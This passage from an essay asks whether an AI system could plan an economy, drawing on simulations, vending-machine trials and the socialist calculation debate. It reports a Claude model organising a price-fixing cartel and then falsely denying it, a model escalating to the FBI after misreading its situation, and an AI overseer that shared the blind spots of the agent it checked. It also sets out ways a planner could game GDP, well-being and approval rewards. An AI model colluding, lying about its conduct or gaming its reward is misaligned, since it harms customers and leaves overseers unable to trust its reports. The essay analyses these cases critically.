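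Some simulators use language models as the population. In their survey of rival platforms, Mi and colleagues list EconAgent, with 100 simulated people, and AgentSociety, with more than 10,000. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people spend and save, so their choices may look more human than those of a network trained from scratch. Those choices are still predictions of what people would do, and someone has to check them.

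| Simulated economy | Participants | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Economist* | 4 or 10 workers, 1 planner | Wood, stone and houses |
| Curry and colleagues | 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms, 1 government | 10 |
| Mi and colleagues, TaxAI | Up to 10,000 households, 1 firm, 1 financial intermediary, 1 government | 1 |
| Mi and colleagues, EconGym | Up to 10,000 people, plus firms, banks and public authorities | Depends on the type of market |

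The world has more than eight billion people, so even the larger of these simulations have about one participant for every 800,000 people. Faster computers will narrow that gap, and the TaxAI team hopes to reach a billion participants. Making the simulations realistic is harder than making them larger. In EconGym, larger populations matched the survey more closely on spending, work and wealth. But EconGym made these comparisons under existing American policy, and a planner needs to know what people will do when policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas warned against assuming that old patterns will hold under a new policy, an argument now called the Lucas critique.

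The simulators deal with this problem in two ways, and each has a drawback. The workers in *The AI Economist* relearn their behaviour whenever taxes change, but they are ideal reward-maximisers, unlike real people. The households in EconGym's experiments imitate real Americans, but they learned from one year of data and do not relearn when the government introduces a new policy.

### Vending machines in simulation and in an office

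A business is much smaller than an economy, and researchers can compare a simulated business with a real one. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI, put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. When it emails a wholesaler, another language model writes the reply, using information it finds online about the real company. A formula calculates sales using each product's normal price, normal sales volume and sensitivity to price, all supplied by a language model, and adjusts for the weekday, season and weather.

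The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who played once, for five hours and without preparation, reached $844. But the person kept making sales to the end, whereas every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude concluded too early that a delivery had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and announced that the business was closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The net worth figures also slightly overstate the models' success because they count unsold stock at cost. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash.

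*Project Vend* then tried the same job in the physical world. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Employees talked to Claude through the office messaging system, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as its wholesaler. The shop lost money. When an employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, Claude only noted the request. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. After an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claude announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

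A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months, when newer Claude models ran the business and it expanded to New York and London. Weekly losses largely disappeared. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper better tools, including customer records and a display of what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting. Anthropic lists these mandatory checks among the changes that helped most.

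Appointing another AI agent as chief executive was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this to the manager and the shopkeeper being the same underlying model, and so sharing many blind spots. If copies of one network ran an economy, they might be poor checks on one another for the same reason.

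The shopkeeper could still be fooled after the improvements. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month until an employee intervened. A 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. After a vote on what to call the chief executive, it announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

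Some of this had already appeared in the simulation, where a model could handle ordinary ordering and pricing and still break down without warning, and where a model that misunderstood its situation might escalate instead of checking. The real shopkeeper did something similar when it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer and sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. But the simulated customers couldn't talk. They responded only to prices and selection, so none of them could beg for a discount or make up an election. Several of the real shop's worst decisions began with conversations of that kind.

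Andon Labs has since made the test harder. The new version runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026). Competition lowers everyone's earnings, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

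Models have also behaved differently in the simulation and in the shop. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude had organised a price-fixing cartel in the competitive version and steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers, which it later denied doing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that a later model, Claude Fable 5, again behaved worse than its immediate predecessor. The office shopkeeper, by contrast, had been too generous. Someone who had watched only one setting would have expected the wrong kind of trouble in the other. But the models, instructions and opponents all differed, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from simulation itself.

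The newest test, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), is larger and closer to real trade. It uses a simulator built from the sales records of a Chinese vending company, in which each model manages 20 machines, one warehouse and a catalogue of 1,372 products for 180 days. The simulated economies above contain far fewer goods, but *AutoVend* has only one decision-maker, and a formula again determines what customers buy. Orders take three days to arrive, food expires, and each visit to a machine costs money. Four of the five language models, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse than a fixed set of stock-control rules. Some improved one part of the business but lost the gain to storage or visiting costs.

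### Reed's argument from missing data

The gap between the simulated customers and the real ones fits a wider argument. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) replies to people who expect AI systems to automate AI research inside a data centre and then quickly become superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks an isolated system would improve at its own tests but disappoint in the outside world. An economic planner that trains in a simulation is in much the same position, though Reed isn't writing about planners.

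Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they have practised. He points to their uneven abilities and to the industry that builds practice tasks for RL. One supplier, Mechanize, describes an engineer spending a week on a task designed to correct a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed suggests that if skills transferred easily between tasks, developers would not need to buy practice tasks for each skill separately.

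Reed then argues that for most work the material for practice doesn't exist. Programming is the exception, because the written record contains the work itself. For most other jobs, the record consists of descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from such a record to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example (better sample efficiency) would not help where there are no examples.

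He also argues that simulation cannot fill the gap, for two reasons. First, a system without access to the real task cannot tell whether its simulated practice is making it better. As a warning, he cites SWE-bench, a test of software repair where human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that pass automatic grading. Second, he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that some facts come into being only when people buy and sell, so nobody, however clever, can collect them beforehand. He concludes that AI will have to gain most of its skills by working throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

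The claim about practice is too strong, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no special training for vending machines and still outscored the human novice on average. The claim about missing data also needs qualifying, because much of the data Reed calls missing is merely private. Shi and colleagues obtained six months of orders from 99 machines, covering 220,128 items, and other firms keep similar records. Reed partly accepts this when he advises the owners of such records to bargain hard over them.

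His strongest point is the one about buyers and sellers, and AutoVend supports it well. When Shi and colleagues tested their simulator on weeks of sales they had held back, it reproduced the total volume to within 0.7%, though it was much less accurate for individual machines. But they could not confirm from the records how customers would respond to different prices, so they chose those values themselves, assuming that a 1% price rise cuts a product's appeal by between 2.4% and 3.5%, depending on the location. A model that learns to set prices in this simulator is therefore partly learning their assumptions.

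The umbrella shop shows what such an error might cost. If a 1% price rise always cuts sales by e%, the most profitable price is

cost × e / (e − 1)

If umbrellas cost the shop $4 each and e is 3.5, the best price is $5.60. If real customers are less sensitive to price, with e at 2.4, the best price is $6.86, and a shop that kept charging $5.60 would earn about 9% less than it could. The shop could correct this modest loss by trying a few prices. An economic planner depends on thousands of such responses at once, including how people work, save, hire and move house, and it can rarely try a few values and compare the results.

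Reed's argument therefore applies more strongly to some skills than to others. A planner can practise arithmetic, scheduling and stock control in a simulation, because the same rules apply outside it. But it can learn how people will react to something new only if the simulation already reproduces those reactions correctly.

Small real markets offer a way around this problem. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them, and no person intervened once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, which is the kind of repetition that RL needs and a national economy cannot provide, but goods changed hands in only one version. Trials of this kind are still tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines, just over 500 users and about $14,000 in total sales.

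### Fast learners and transferable skills

Reed considers whether a system could leave the data centre knowing nothing about the economy, provided it could learn extremely quickly once it arrived. Researchers call learning during use "continual learning". Reed doubts that anyone could develop such an ability in isolation, because choosing between two learning methods requires testing them on a wide range of real problems. He notes that human learning evolved in response to such a range.

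The example of evolution can also count against him. Humans evolved to hunt, gather and get along in small groups, and the same ability to learn later let some of them reach the moon. The problems that shape a good learner apparently don't have to resemble the ones it later faces. If so, a large and varied set of artificial tasks might be enough, even if none of them accurately simulates an economy.

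Current agents are still far from learning quickly in business. The first office shopkeeper resumed its discounts within days of saying it would end them. Shi and colleagues found that the models in AutoVend had trouble using feedback to make better decisions, even though they could keep a permanent notebook and had 180 days of results to learn from. These limits may not last. But noise in the growth figures also limits what a national planner can learn, and better learning cannot remove that limit. Fast learning would help most in a shop, where new sales arrive every hour.

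The other reply to Reed is that skills transfer, so practice on many tasks prepares a system for tasks it has never seen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared RL with the early days of pretraining, when language models began to generalise beyond the text they had learned from. On this view, RL seems piecemeal because developers have so far used too narrow a range of tasks. Reed finds the comparison weak and says the companies should have better evidence after more than a year of heavy investment. His own evidence from the market for practice tasks isn't decisive either, because a company might pay for practice on one task to improve at it quickly, even if the practice also helps elsewhere. Employers similarly pay to train graduates who already learn well.

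Project Vend provides some evidence for transfer. Anthropic did not train a model for shopkeeping between the two phases, yet the business improved when it switched to newer general models. The tools and instructions improved at the same time, though, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the models. A cleaner test, which none of the trials described here ran, would train one of two copies of a model by RL on vending machines and then have each copy run a supermarket.

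The same shop also shows that transfer can do harm. Anthropic suspects that many of the shopkeeper's mistakes came from its training as a helpful assistant, which rewarded it for pleasing users. The model carried that habit into a job where pleasing every customer loses money. Anthropic had suggested that RL on business decisions might eventually correct this by rewarding sound choices and discouraging sales at a loss. A network trained on other work before it ran an economy would bring its habits as well as its skills, and some of those habits might be hard to notice until the stakes were high.

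Even if skills transferred perfectly between businesses, running firms would differ from running an economy. A shop takes taxes, interest rates and pensions as given, while a planner changes them, and changes in one affect the others. Mi and colleagues tested these interactions in EconGym with three established rules, one each for taxes, interest rates and retirement. The tax and interest-rate rules together kept the economy going longer than either did alone. Adding the retirement rule produced the weakest overall result of the six combinations they tried, although it is a respectable rule in its own field. The best result came when an RL agent replaced the retirement rule and adapted to the other two. A network trained in every shop in a country might predict very well how customers respond to prices and still have had no practice at changing the pension age.

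## Whether one planner could compute and know enough

However well it was trained, the network would have to decide how much steel each factory gets and how many umbrellas go to each shop. Economists have argued for a century about whether any single planner could make such decisions well.

### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the dispute in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He considered a state that owns every factory and machine but lets people swap the consumer goods it gives them. A smoker might trade one cigar for five cigarettes, so consumer goods would still have something like prices. But nobody would trade blast furnaces, because the state would own them all, and nothing would show what a blast furnace was worth compared with a railway wagon. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*,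 give the example of railway track. Even if platinum made better rails than steel, using it would be wasteful, and builders know this because platinum costs so much more. Without prices, an engineer could not tell which of the methods that work are worth using.

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planner could find the missing prices by trial and error. A central board would announce a price for every input, and the managers of state firms would treat those prices as fixed and keep their costs as low as they could. The board would raise the price of steel if firms ordered more than was available, and lower it if steel piled up in warehouses. Suppose 1,000 tonnes are available each month, and factories order 1,200 at $500 a tonne. Each extra dollar on the price cuts orders by a tonne, and the board adds half a dollar for every tonne of shortage. The price then rises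 to $600, $650, $675 and on towards $700, and the shortage halves each time, falling below two tonnes after seven adjustments.

Friedrich Hayek objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts behind such a calculation are never all available to one mind. He was thinking of what a shipper knows about half-empty steamers, or a manager about an idle machine. Statistics leave much of this out, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people use such knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why. Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only because things change. If Lange's board adjusted its prices once a month, the seven adjustments would take seven months, and by then the factories would probably need a different amount of steel.

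These arguments involve three obstacles, and AI affects each differently. A planner has to compute a good plan from the facts it has. It has to collect facts that are scattered among millions of people, some of whom would rather not reveal them. It also has to discover facts that nobody knows yet, such as how many people would buy a product that doesn't exist. Lange came to see the problem as mostly computation. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he proposed putting the equations on an electronic computer, which he said would solve them in less than a second.

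### Planning in the Soviet Union and Chile

The Soviet Union planned its economy centrally for about sixty years, mostly with crude tools. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) describes how planners set yearly output targets for each good and tried to match them to the available inputs using balance sheets and hand calculation. One researcher complained of spending 90% of the time cleaning data and 10% modelling. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, writes in a foreword to Mises's essay that the government set 22 million prices, 460,000 wage rates and more than 90 million work quotas. He also recalls another Soviet economist, Nikolai Fedorenko, joking that computers would need 30,000 years to produce a fully balanced plan for the next year.

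Bad incentives added to the problems of Soviet planning. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), which discusses *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about that system, points out that factory bosses judged by the number of items they produce do better making ten million defective ones than slightly fewer good ones. But the review adds that, in Spufford's account, the main trouble was getting the right materials to the right factories.

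The Soviet Union showed that a single planner can run a large economy for decades while allocating resources badly. The claim that a single AI could be put in charge of the world economy allows for such bad allocation. Soviet planners had weak computers, unreliable data and a dictatorship all at once, so their record can't be used to tell which obstacle mattered most.

Chile tried computerised planning for a much shorter time. Salvador Allende's government launched a system called Cybersyn in 1972 to help run the national economy, and the coup of 1973 ended it. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* reports that the system included an early attempt to sample people's needs and adjust production to them. Cybersyn ran for only about a year, under a government in crisis, which is too little to tell whether the idea could have worked.

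### How long the calculation takes

The mathematics of planning came from a practical problem. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was asked to help plan plywood production, and the method that resulted is now called linear programming, as C4SS's *Mathematical Optimization and the Economic Calculation Problem* recounts. A linear programme has the form

maximise v · y, subject to Cy ≤ x

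Here y lists the quantities to produce, v gives the value of one unit of each product, x lists the available resources, and C gives how much of each resource each product uses.

Suppose a workshop has 120 metres of cloth and 60 hours of labour. An umbrella takes one metre and one hour and is worth $10. A raincoat takes three metres and one hour and is worth $18. Making only umbrellas brings in $600, and making only raincoats brings in $720. The best plan is 30 of each, worth $840. One more metre of cloth would add $4 to that total, and one more hour of labour would add $6. These figures, called shadow prices, are the kind of price that Mises thought a planner would lack. The workshop's manager could calculate them without trading any cloth, but only because the manager already knew what each product was worth and what it required.

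A national economy needs the same calculation on a vastly larger scale. The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out how much larger in an essay on *Red Plenty*. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, gives the number of steps that the best methods need, in the worst case, as proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows in step with n, the time grows as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger therefore takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher answer saves little, because ε appears only inside a logarithm.

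Soviet industry made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi wrote that good software could handle a problem of that size in a few minutes on a desktop computer, then generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate quantity for each product in each place. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and because computing time grows much faster than the number of quantities, one second becomes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

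The formula doesn't match the desktop time. With 12 million for both n and m, and leaving out the last factor, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ steps. A desktop that performs 100 billion steps a second would need more than five million years for that, whereas Shalizi says the software needs minutes. They differ because the formula gives an upper limit that holds even for the hardest problem of a given size, and real planning problems are much easier, partly because each product uses only a few of the millions of possible inputs. Shalizi uses the formula only to estimate how fast the time grows. But if real problems are easier than the worst case, the time they need may also grow more slowly, in which case the estimate of a thousand years is too high.

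Computers have also become much faster. If a large AI data centre performs 10²¹ simple operations a second, roughly a million chips at 10¹⁵ each, Shalizi's problem would take the following times, depending on whether the estimate starts from his figure of one second on a desktop or from the formula.

| Quantities to choose | Starting from one second on a desktop | Using the worst-case formula |
|---|---|---|
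| 12 million (one place) | Far less than a second | About 5 hours |
| 12 billion (a thousand places) | About 3 seconds | About 17 million years |
| 12 trillion (a million places) | About 3,200 years | About 5 × 10¹⁷ years |

The first column of times is closer to what real software achieves, but it is too optimistic about how easily the work can be divided. A data centre is fast because its chips work at the same time, and a planning problem is hard to split among them when every product competes for the same labour and steel. A follow-up essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (Shalizi, 2012), explains that a problem is easy to divide only if it has a special structure, which economic problems probably lack. Planning also needs more precise arithmetic than AI training does. But even if the data centre ran at only a ten-thousandth of its full speed, three seconds would become about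 nine hours, which is quick enough for a yearly plan and perhaps for a daily one.

Shalizi expected computers to need about half a century to become fast enough for this. If the assumed speed is right, they have achieved most of that increase in speed in fourteen years, largely by using so many chips together. The thousand-year estimate is therefore no longer a good reason to think central planning impossible. The estimate in the last row of the table is still a good reason to think a more detailed plan impossible, and today's world economy has many more products than the Soviet Union had.

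Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who defends central planning, has argued that the calculation was never that hard. His method takes time proportional to kn × log(1/ε), where n is the number of products, k is the average number of inputs per product and ε is the acceptable error. With 12 billion products, a hundred inputs each and twenty rounds of correction, a desktop computer would finish in about four minutes. Shalizi replies that this solves an easier problem than Kantorovich's, which was to choose among the possible plans. Cockshott's method adds up the resources a plan requires after somebody has decided how much of everything to make and how to make it.

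Lange's proposal to set prices and leave the rest to firms saves no computation either, because finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan. Shalizi, citing the economist Rob Axtell, notes that trading between pairs of people can reach workable prices with much less calculation. But such an economy is a market, and its prices depend on who happened to trade first.

### What a faster computer does not supply

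In a linear programme, the ten-thousandth umbrella takes exactly as much cloth and labour as the first, but much of the economy doesn't work that way. Shalizi gives the example of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew, fuel and a runway whether it carries one passenger or two hundred. The planner has to decide whether to run the flight at all, and when there are many such decisions, no general method is sure to find the best plan in a reasonable time. But markets don't find the best plan under these conditions either, and tend to produce monopolies. A planner would only have to find a better plan than the market does, and computers often find good answers to problems they can't solve perfectly.

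The numbers in C are a more serious difficulty because somebody has to measure them. If each of the 12 billion quantities depends on ten inputs, and a person could check each figure in one minute, the checking would take a million people a year of full-time work. A thousand people would be enough if every factory used the same recipe for the same product, but factories differ, and Kantorovich criticised rival methods for averaging over such differences. Sensors and company records could supply many of the figures automatically. Random errors in them would do limited harm, because some planning methods allow for noise, but Shalizi says there is no good mathematical remedy for people who lie to the planner.

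The figures also go out of date. A machine breaks, a harvest fails, or customers lose interest in a style of coat. The data centre could recompute the plan overnight, but the new plan would be no better than its information about that day's changes.

### Can AI collect local knowledge?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig say they think AI will weaken Hayek's argument considerably. They point out that a local shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, and that Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from its tills. AI systems can read old paperwork, learn from recordings of skilled workers and find patterns that no person has noticed, so a firm can copy and move knowledge that once belonged to the person on the spot.

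Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Each party puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then share the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule that gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. Ownership matters because it determines what a manager could still earn if she fell out with headquarters.

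Two numbers decide which arrangement is better. λ measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of the effort's value that she could realise without headquarters. When headquarters owns the cafés, the part of her incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6. When she owns her café, it is 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if

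λ > 1 + 3α

and since it also strengthens the incentives of headquarters, this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, coordination has to make her effort at least 60% more valuable.

The result reverses when the manager cannot pass her knowledge on. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the ovens, because they are useless without what she knows, and local ownership is better however large λ is. This theorem formalizes Hayek's argument, but AI may be undermining its assumption that such knowledge cannot be passed on.

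Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider limits on attention. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, their condition for central ownership becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With a hundred cafés and α still at a fifth, λ must be above 12 if headquarters can follow ten cafés, but only above about 1.2 if it can follow all hundred. AI raises K, so central control is better in many more cases. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may sometimes be better even when the condition isn't met.

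Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that work against centralization. Some local knowledge may be hard to copy, especially knowledge of rare situations for which there is little data, and a decision that can't wait for a signal to travel has to be made nearby. AI may also give local managers knowledge that only headquarters used to have. Even AI agents cannot write contracts that cover everything, so an agent on the spot may need authority to act when something unforeseen happens. Laws may require a human decision, and people may prefer a human judge. The two economists expect most of these forces to weaken as AI improves.

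Their evidence comes mainly from retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has grown from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today.

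This is good evidence that information technology helps large firms plan, but those firms plan inside a market. Walmart knows what a lorry costs because other companies also buy lorries, and it learns that it has stocked the wrong coat when customers go to a competitor. The model also depends on outside prices, because it takes the value of what the cafés produce as given. A planner in charge of everything would have no outside prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have shown how AI could make the collecting obstacle much smaller, and with it part of the computing obstacle, but they say less about discovery.

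### Facts that nobody has yet

Boettke and colleagues rely mostly on the argument, which Reed also makes, that people create many of the facts a planner wants by buying, selling and trying things. Nobody could have found the demand for the iPhone in records of landline telephones. They add that much economic skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words, as with riding a bicycle. A planner with a powerful computer might know more than any single firm, but they argue that all the firms together, each with its own computer, would always use more knowledge than the planner.

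The argument from tacit skill is somewhat weaker now, because neural networks learn from examples and are good at learning skills that nobody can write down as rules. A network trained on the work of thousands of buyers may learn what those buyers could never explain. The argument from numbers is also incomplete, because a planner could put a copy of its network in every shop. But those copies couldn't observe choices that people have not yet had the chance to make.

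A planner can give people that chance, for example by putting a new kind of folding umbrella on sale and seeing who buys it. But one planner may be worse than a market at deciding which ideas deserve a trial. Suppose any one lender has a 90% chance of rejecting an odd but excellent idea. If the inventor can approach twenty lenders who judge independently, the chance that all of them refuse is only about 12%. It stays at 90% if a single planner decides, or if the twenty lenders are copies of one network that judge alike. The market also funds more bad ideas as a result, though the lenders who back them bear much of the loss. A planner could imitate the market by funding some proposals at random or by training networks that disagree with one another. The need to discover good ideas is therefore a reason to have many independent judges, which is a stronger objection to relying on one network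 than to using AI.

Martinelli makes a stronger claim, that AI planning is impossible in principle. He classifies agents by what they can do. A speed camera only reacts when a car goes too fast. A chess program can choose how to pursue a goal, but somebody else gave it the goal. In his view, only human beings create new goals of their own, and entrepreneurs keep an economy adapted to people's wants by doing this. Better computers would not help, he argues, because a planning system could pursue only the aims its makers gave it.

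Martinelli's examples don't support so strong a conclusion. His entrepreneurs decide to buy copper abroad or to sell a remote control for washing machines. He describes these as intermediate goals that serve a general aim of making a profit. An AI agent told to make a profit can set intermediate goals too. The agents in the vending trials chose their own products and suppliers, though not always wisely. Martinelli may be right that no AI has ultimate aims of its own, but he hasn't shown that an entrepreneur needs them.

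In Project Syndicate in 2023, the economist Daron Acemoglu also stressed that markets create information and adapt to change, and he doubted that AI could do all the computing and gathering of information that markets do. His main objection, however, is about power, and it would stand even if all three obstacles disappeared. He argues that the famine that killed some five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s was not caused by a lack of information, since Stalin had enough to find the grain and take it. A planner that knows more can do more harm if its aims are bad. Acemoglu also worries that a few private AI companies may come to control much of the information that people rely on, and he favours regulation to keep decisions decentralised.

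### Whether a learned network is different

Mises and Hayek were arguing against people who wanted to plan by solving equations, which a trained network doesn't need to do. It could learn which deliveries tend to prevent shortages, much as AlphaGo Zero learned good moves without calculating every possible game. Martinelli notes that Lange's scheme resembles a neural network, since each industry responds to shortages in the industries next to it and the adjustments gradually spread.

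Such a network largely avoids the computing problem, but its plan is no longer guaranteed to be close to the best one. It would still have to collect information, because knowing how factories usually behave doesn't reveal that a particular factory was damaged last night. Prices may also be a bigger problem than they seem, because the network would have learned about the economy from records of markets.

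In a later passage that Econlib reproduces, Mises grants that a new socialist government could rely for a while on experience from the capitalist past, but asks what use the prices of 1900 would be to a director in 1949. A network trained on today's prices would face the same problem. It might plan well at first, and for longer than a human board could, because it would also have learned how prices respond to events such as a mine closing. But if its own orders replaced the market, there would be no new market prices, and each year it would have to extrapolate further from its training data.

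The network could set prices and adjust them as inventories rose or fell. This is Lange's trial-and-error method, which a computer could repeat every hour instead of every month. It would work best for existing goods that people buy often, which make up a large part of what an economy produces. The network could instead keep real markets and intervene in them, as a central bank does when it sets interest rates. Shalizi considers that kind of planning much easier than Kantorovich's. But the more the network left to markets, the less it would be running the economy in the sense of allocating every resource.

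### Reasons to misreport

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who uses machine learning in his own research, thinks that better AI does not address the hardest part of the problem. *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) raises the shortage of data on whole economies and the Lucas critique, but its main argument is about the difficulty of collecting information, particularly when people have reasons to hide what they know.

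His example is the teaching timetable in his department at the University of Pennsylvania. About 32 professors say which courses they would like to teach and when, and someone with a spreadsheet can find the best allocation in a couple of hours. But a professor who wouldn't much mind teaching a large new course has no reason to admit it, because the extra work brings no extra pay. So he asks for a small class on an old subject. The department could ask everyone to name a price for each course, but if he thinks his colleagues dislike the large course, he will name a higher price than he would accept. A cleverer algorithm would still be finding the best allocation for false preferences.

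Soviet managers had similar reasons to hide what their factories could do, since admitting to spare capacity was likely to bring a harder target. AI would help a planner detect this, because it could compare a factory's reports with its electricity use, its deliveries and pictures of its yard. It could also check every factory at once, which no ministry could do. Managers would then find it much harder to keep lying about physical quantities. The planner would have more trouble catching lies about effort and preference, because cameras can't record how much a professor would mind teaching on Friday.

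Economists know of rules that make it in people's interest to tell the truth. Suppose three workshops want the same machine, which is worth $90 a day to one, $70 to another and $40 to the third. The planner gives it to the highest bidder but charges the second-highest bid, so the first workshop gets the machine for $70 a day. It can't lower that price by bidding less than $90, and it might lose the machine if it tried. Fernández-Villaverde concedes in a footnote that a truthful scheme like this might exist for his timetable, but doubts it would work for anything much larger, especially when the same people deal with one another year after year. AI might make complicated schemes easier to design and run. But they would still have to reward people for telling the truth, and a planner that did this with money across the whole economy would have recreated much of the market.

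Replacing the managers with AI could change the problem more than monitoring them does. If copies of the planner's network ran every factory and all shared its aim, none would have a motive to hide its factory's capacity. But if each copy were rewarded for its own factory's results, it would have the same reasons to mislead the planner that Soviet managers had. Claude's false denials in the competitive vending test suggest that a model may act on such reasons. In either case, a family that wants a larger flat could still gain by exaggerating its need.

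## What such a system would be rewarded for

Even if every factory reported honestly and the planner could compute any plan, somebody would still have to choose the reward it is trained to maximize. The obvious candidates are output, profit, measured well-being and human approval. People already judge companies and governments by all of these, but a planner could raise any of them without giving people what they wanted.

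### Output

Governments usually measure output as gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year. GDP mostly leaves out unpaid work, so a planner could easily raise it by turning unpaid work into paid work. If two parents stop looking after their own children and each pays the other $30,000 a year to do it, GDP rises by $60,000, but the children get no more care than before.

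A less obvious weakness of growth figures is that they depend on which year's prices statisticians use. Statisticians value both years' output at the same prices to keep inflation out of the figures. The table describes an economy that makes only umbrellas and phones.

| | Umbrellas made | Phones made | Price of an umbrella | Price of a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 10 | $10 | $100 |
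| Year 2 | 80 | 20 | $10 | $10 |

At year 1 prices, output rises 40%, from $2,000 to $2,800. At year 2 prices, it falls about 9%, from $1,100 to $1,000. Both answers are correct. They differ because phones became ten times cheaper, so doubling the number of phones adds much more to measured output at year 1 prices than at year 2 prices.

Many European statistical offices measure each year's growth at the previous year's prices and multiply the yearly results together. A planner that set both production and prices could exploit this. Suppose measured growth is 40% in year 2, and in year 3 the planner restores the quantities and prices of year 1. At year 2 prices, output rises in year 3 from $1,000 to $1,100, or by 10%. The official figures then show growth of 54% over two years (1.4 × 1.1 = 1.54), although the economy is back where it started. The planner could repeat this cycle indefinitely.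 American statisticians take the geometric average of growth at the previous year's prices and growth at the current year's prices. This gives growth of about 13% in year 2 and cancels it in year 3, but a longer cycle of changes can still produce false growth under their formula.

The Stanford economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity", meaning that even the things people buy can't be reduced to one number. This is separate from the usual complaint that GDP ignores leisure and friendship. In Trammell's example, the people of a Mongol empire consume only horses. More horses improve their lives, but only up to a ceiling below the living standard of a middle-class American today. Yet an index that doubles when the quantity of everything doubles will rise without limit as the horses multiply, and will eventually pass the American's level. A planner rewarded according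 to such an index could keep increasing its reward by breeding horses that nobody needs.

### Profit, well-being and approval

If the reward were profit, a planner that owned every umbrella shop in town would have no competitor to keep its prices down. In the first example of the umbrella shop, customers buy ten umbrellas a day at $8 and eight at $10, and the higher price brings in $8 more profit. Competition might have held the price at $8, but the planner would charge $10, and two fewer people a day would buy an umbrella. A language model has already tried something similar, when Claude organised a price-fixing cartel in the competitive vending test.

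Surveys measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose a tenth of the population averages 2 and everyone else averages 7, so that the national average is 6.5. The planner can raise it to 7 by deporting the unhappy tenth. It could also drug people, an example from AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*.

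Human approval is no easier to get right as a reward. If citizens rate the planner every December, it can borrow heavily in November, hand out the money and leave the debt for later. It can also keep its ratings up by hiding its failures.

Designers could combine the four numbers and penalize deportation, drugging and every other trick they thought of. This would stop those tricks, but they would also have to decide how much each number counts, and people disagree about that.

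### What Arrow's theorem implies

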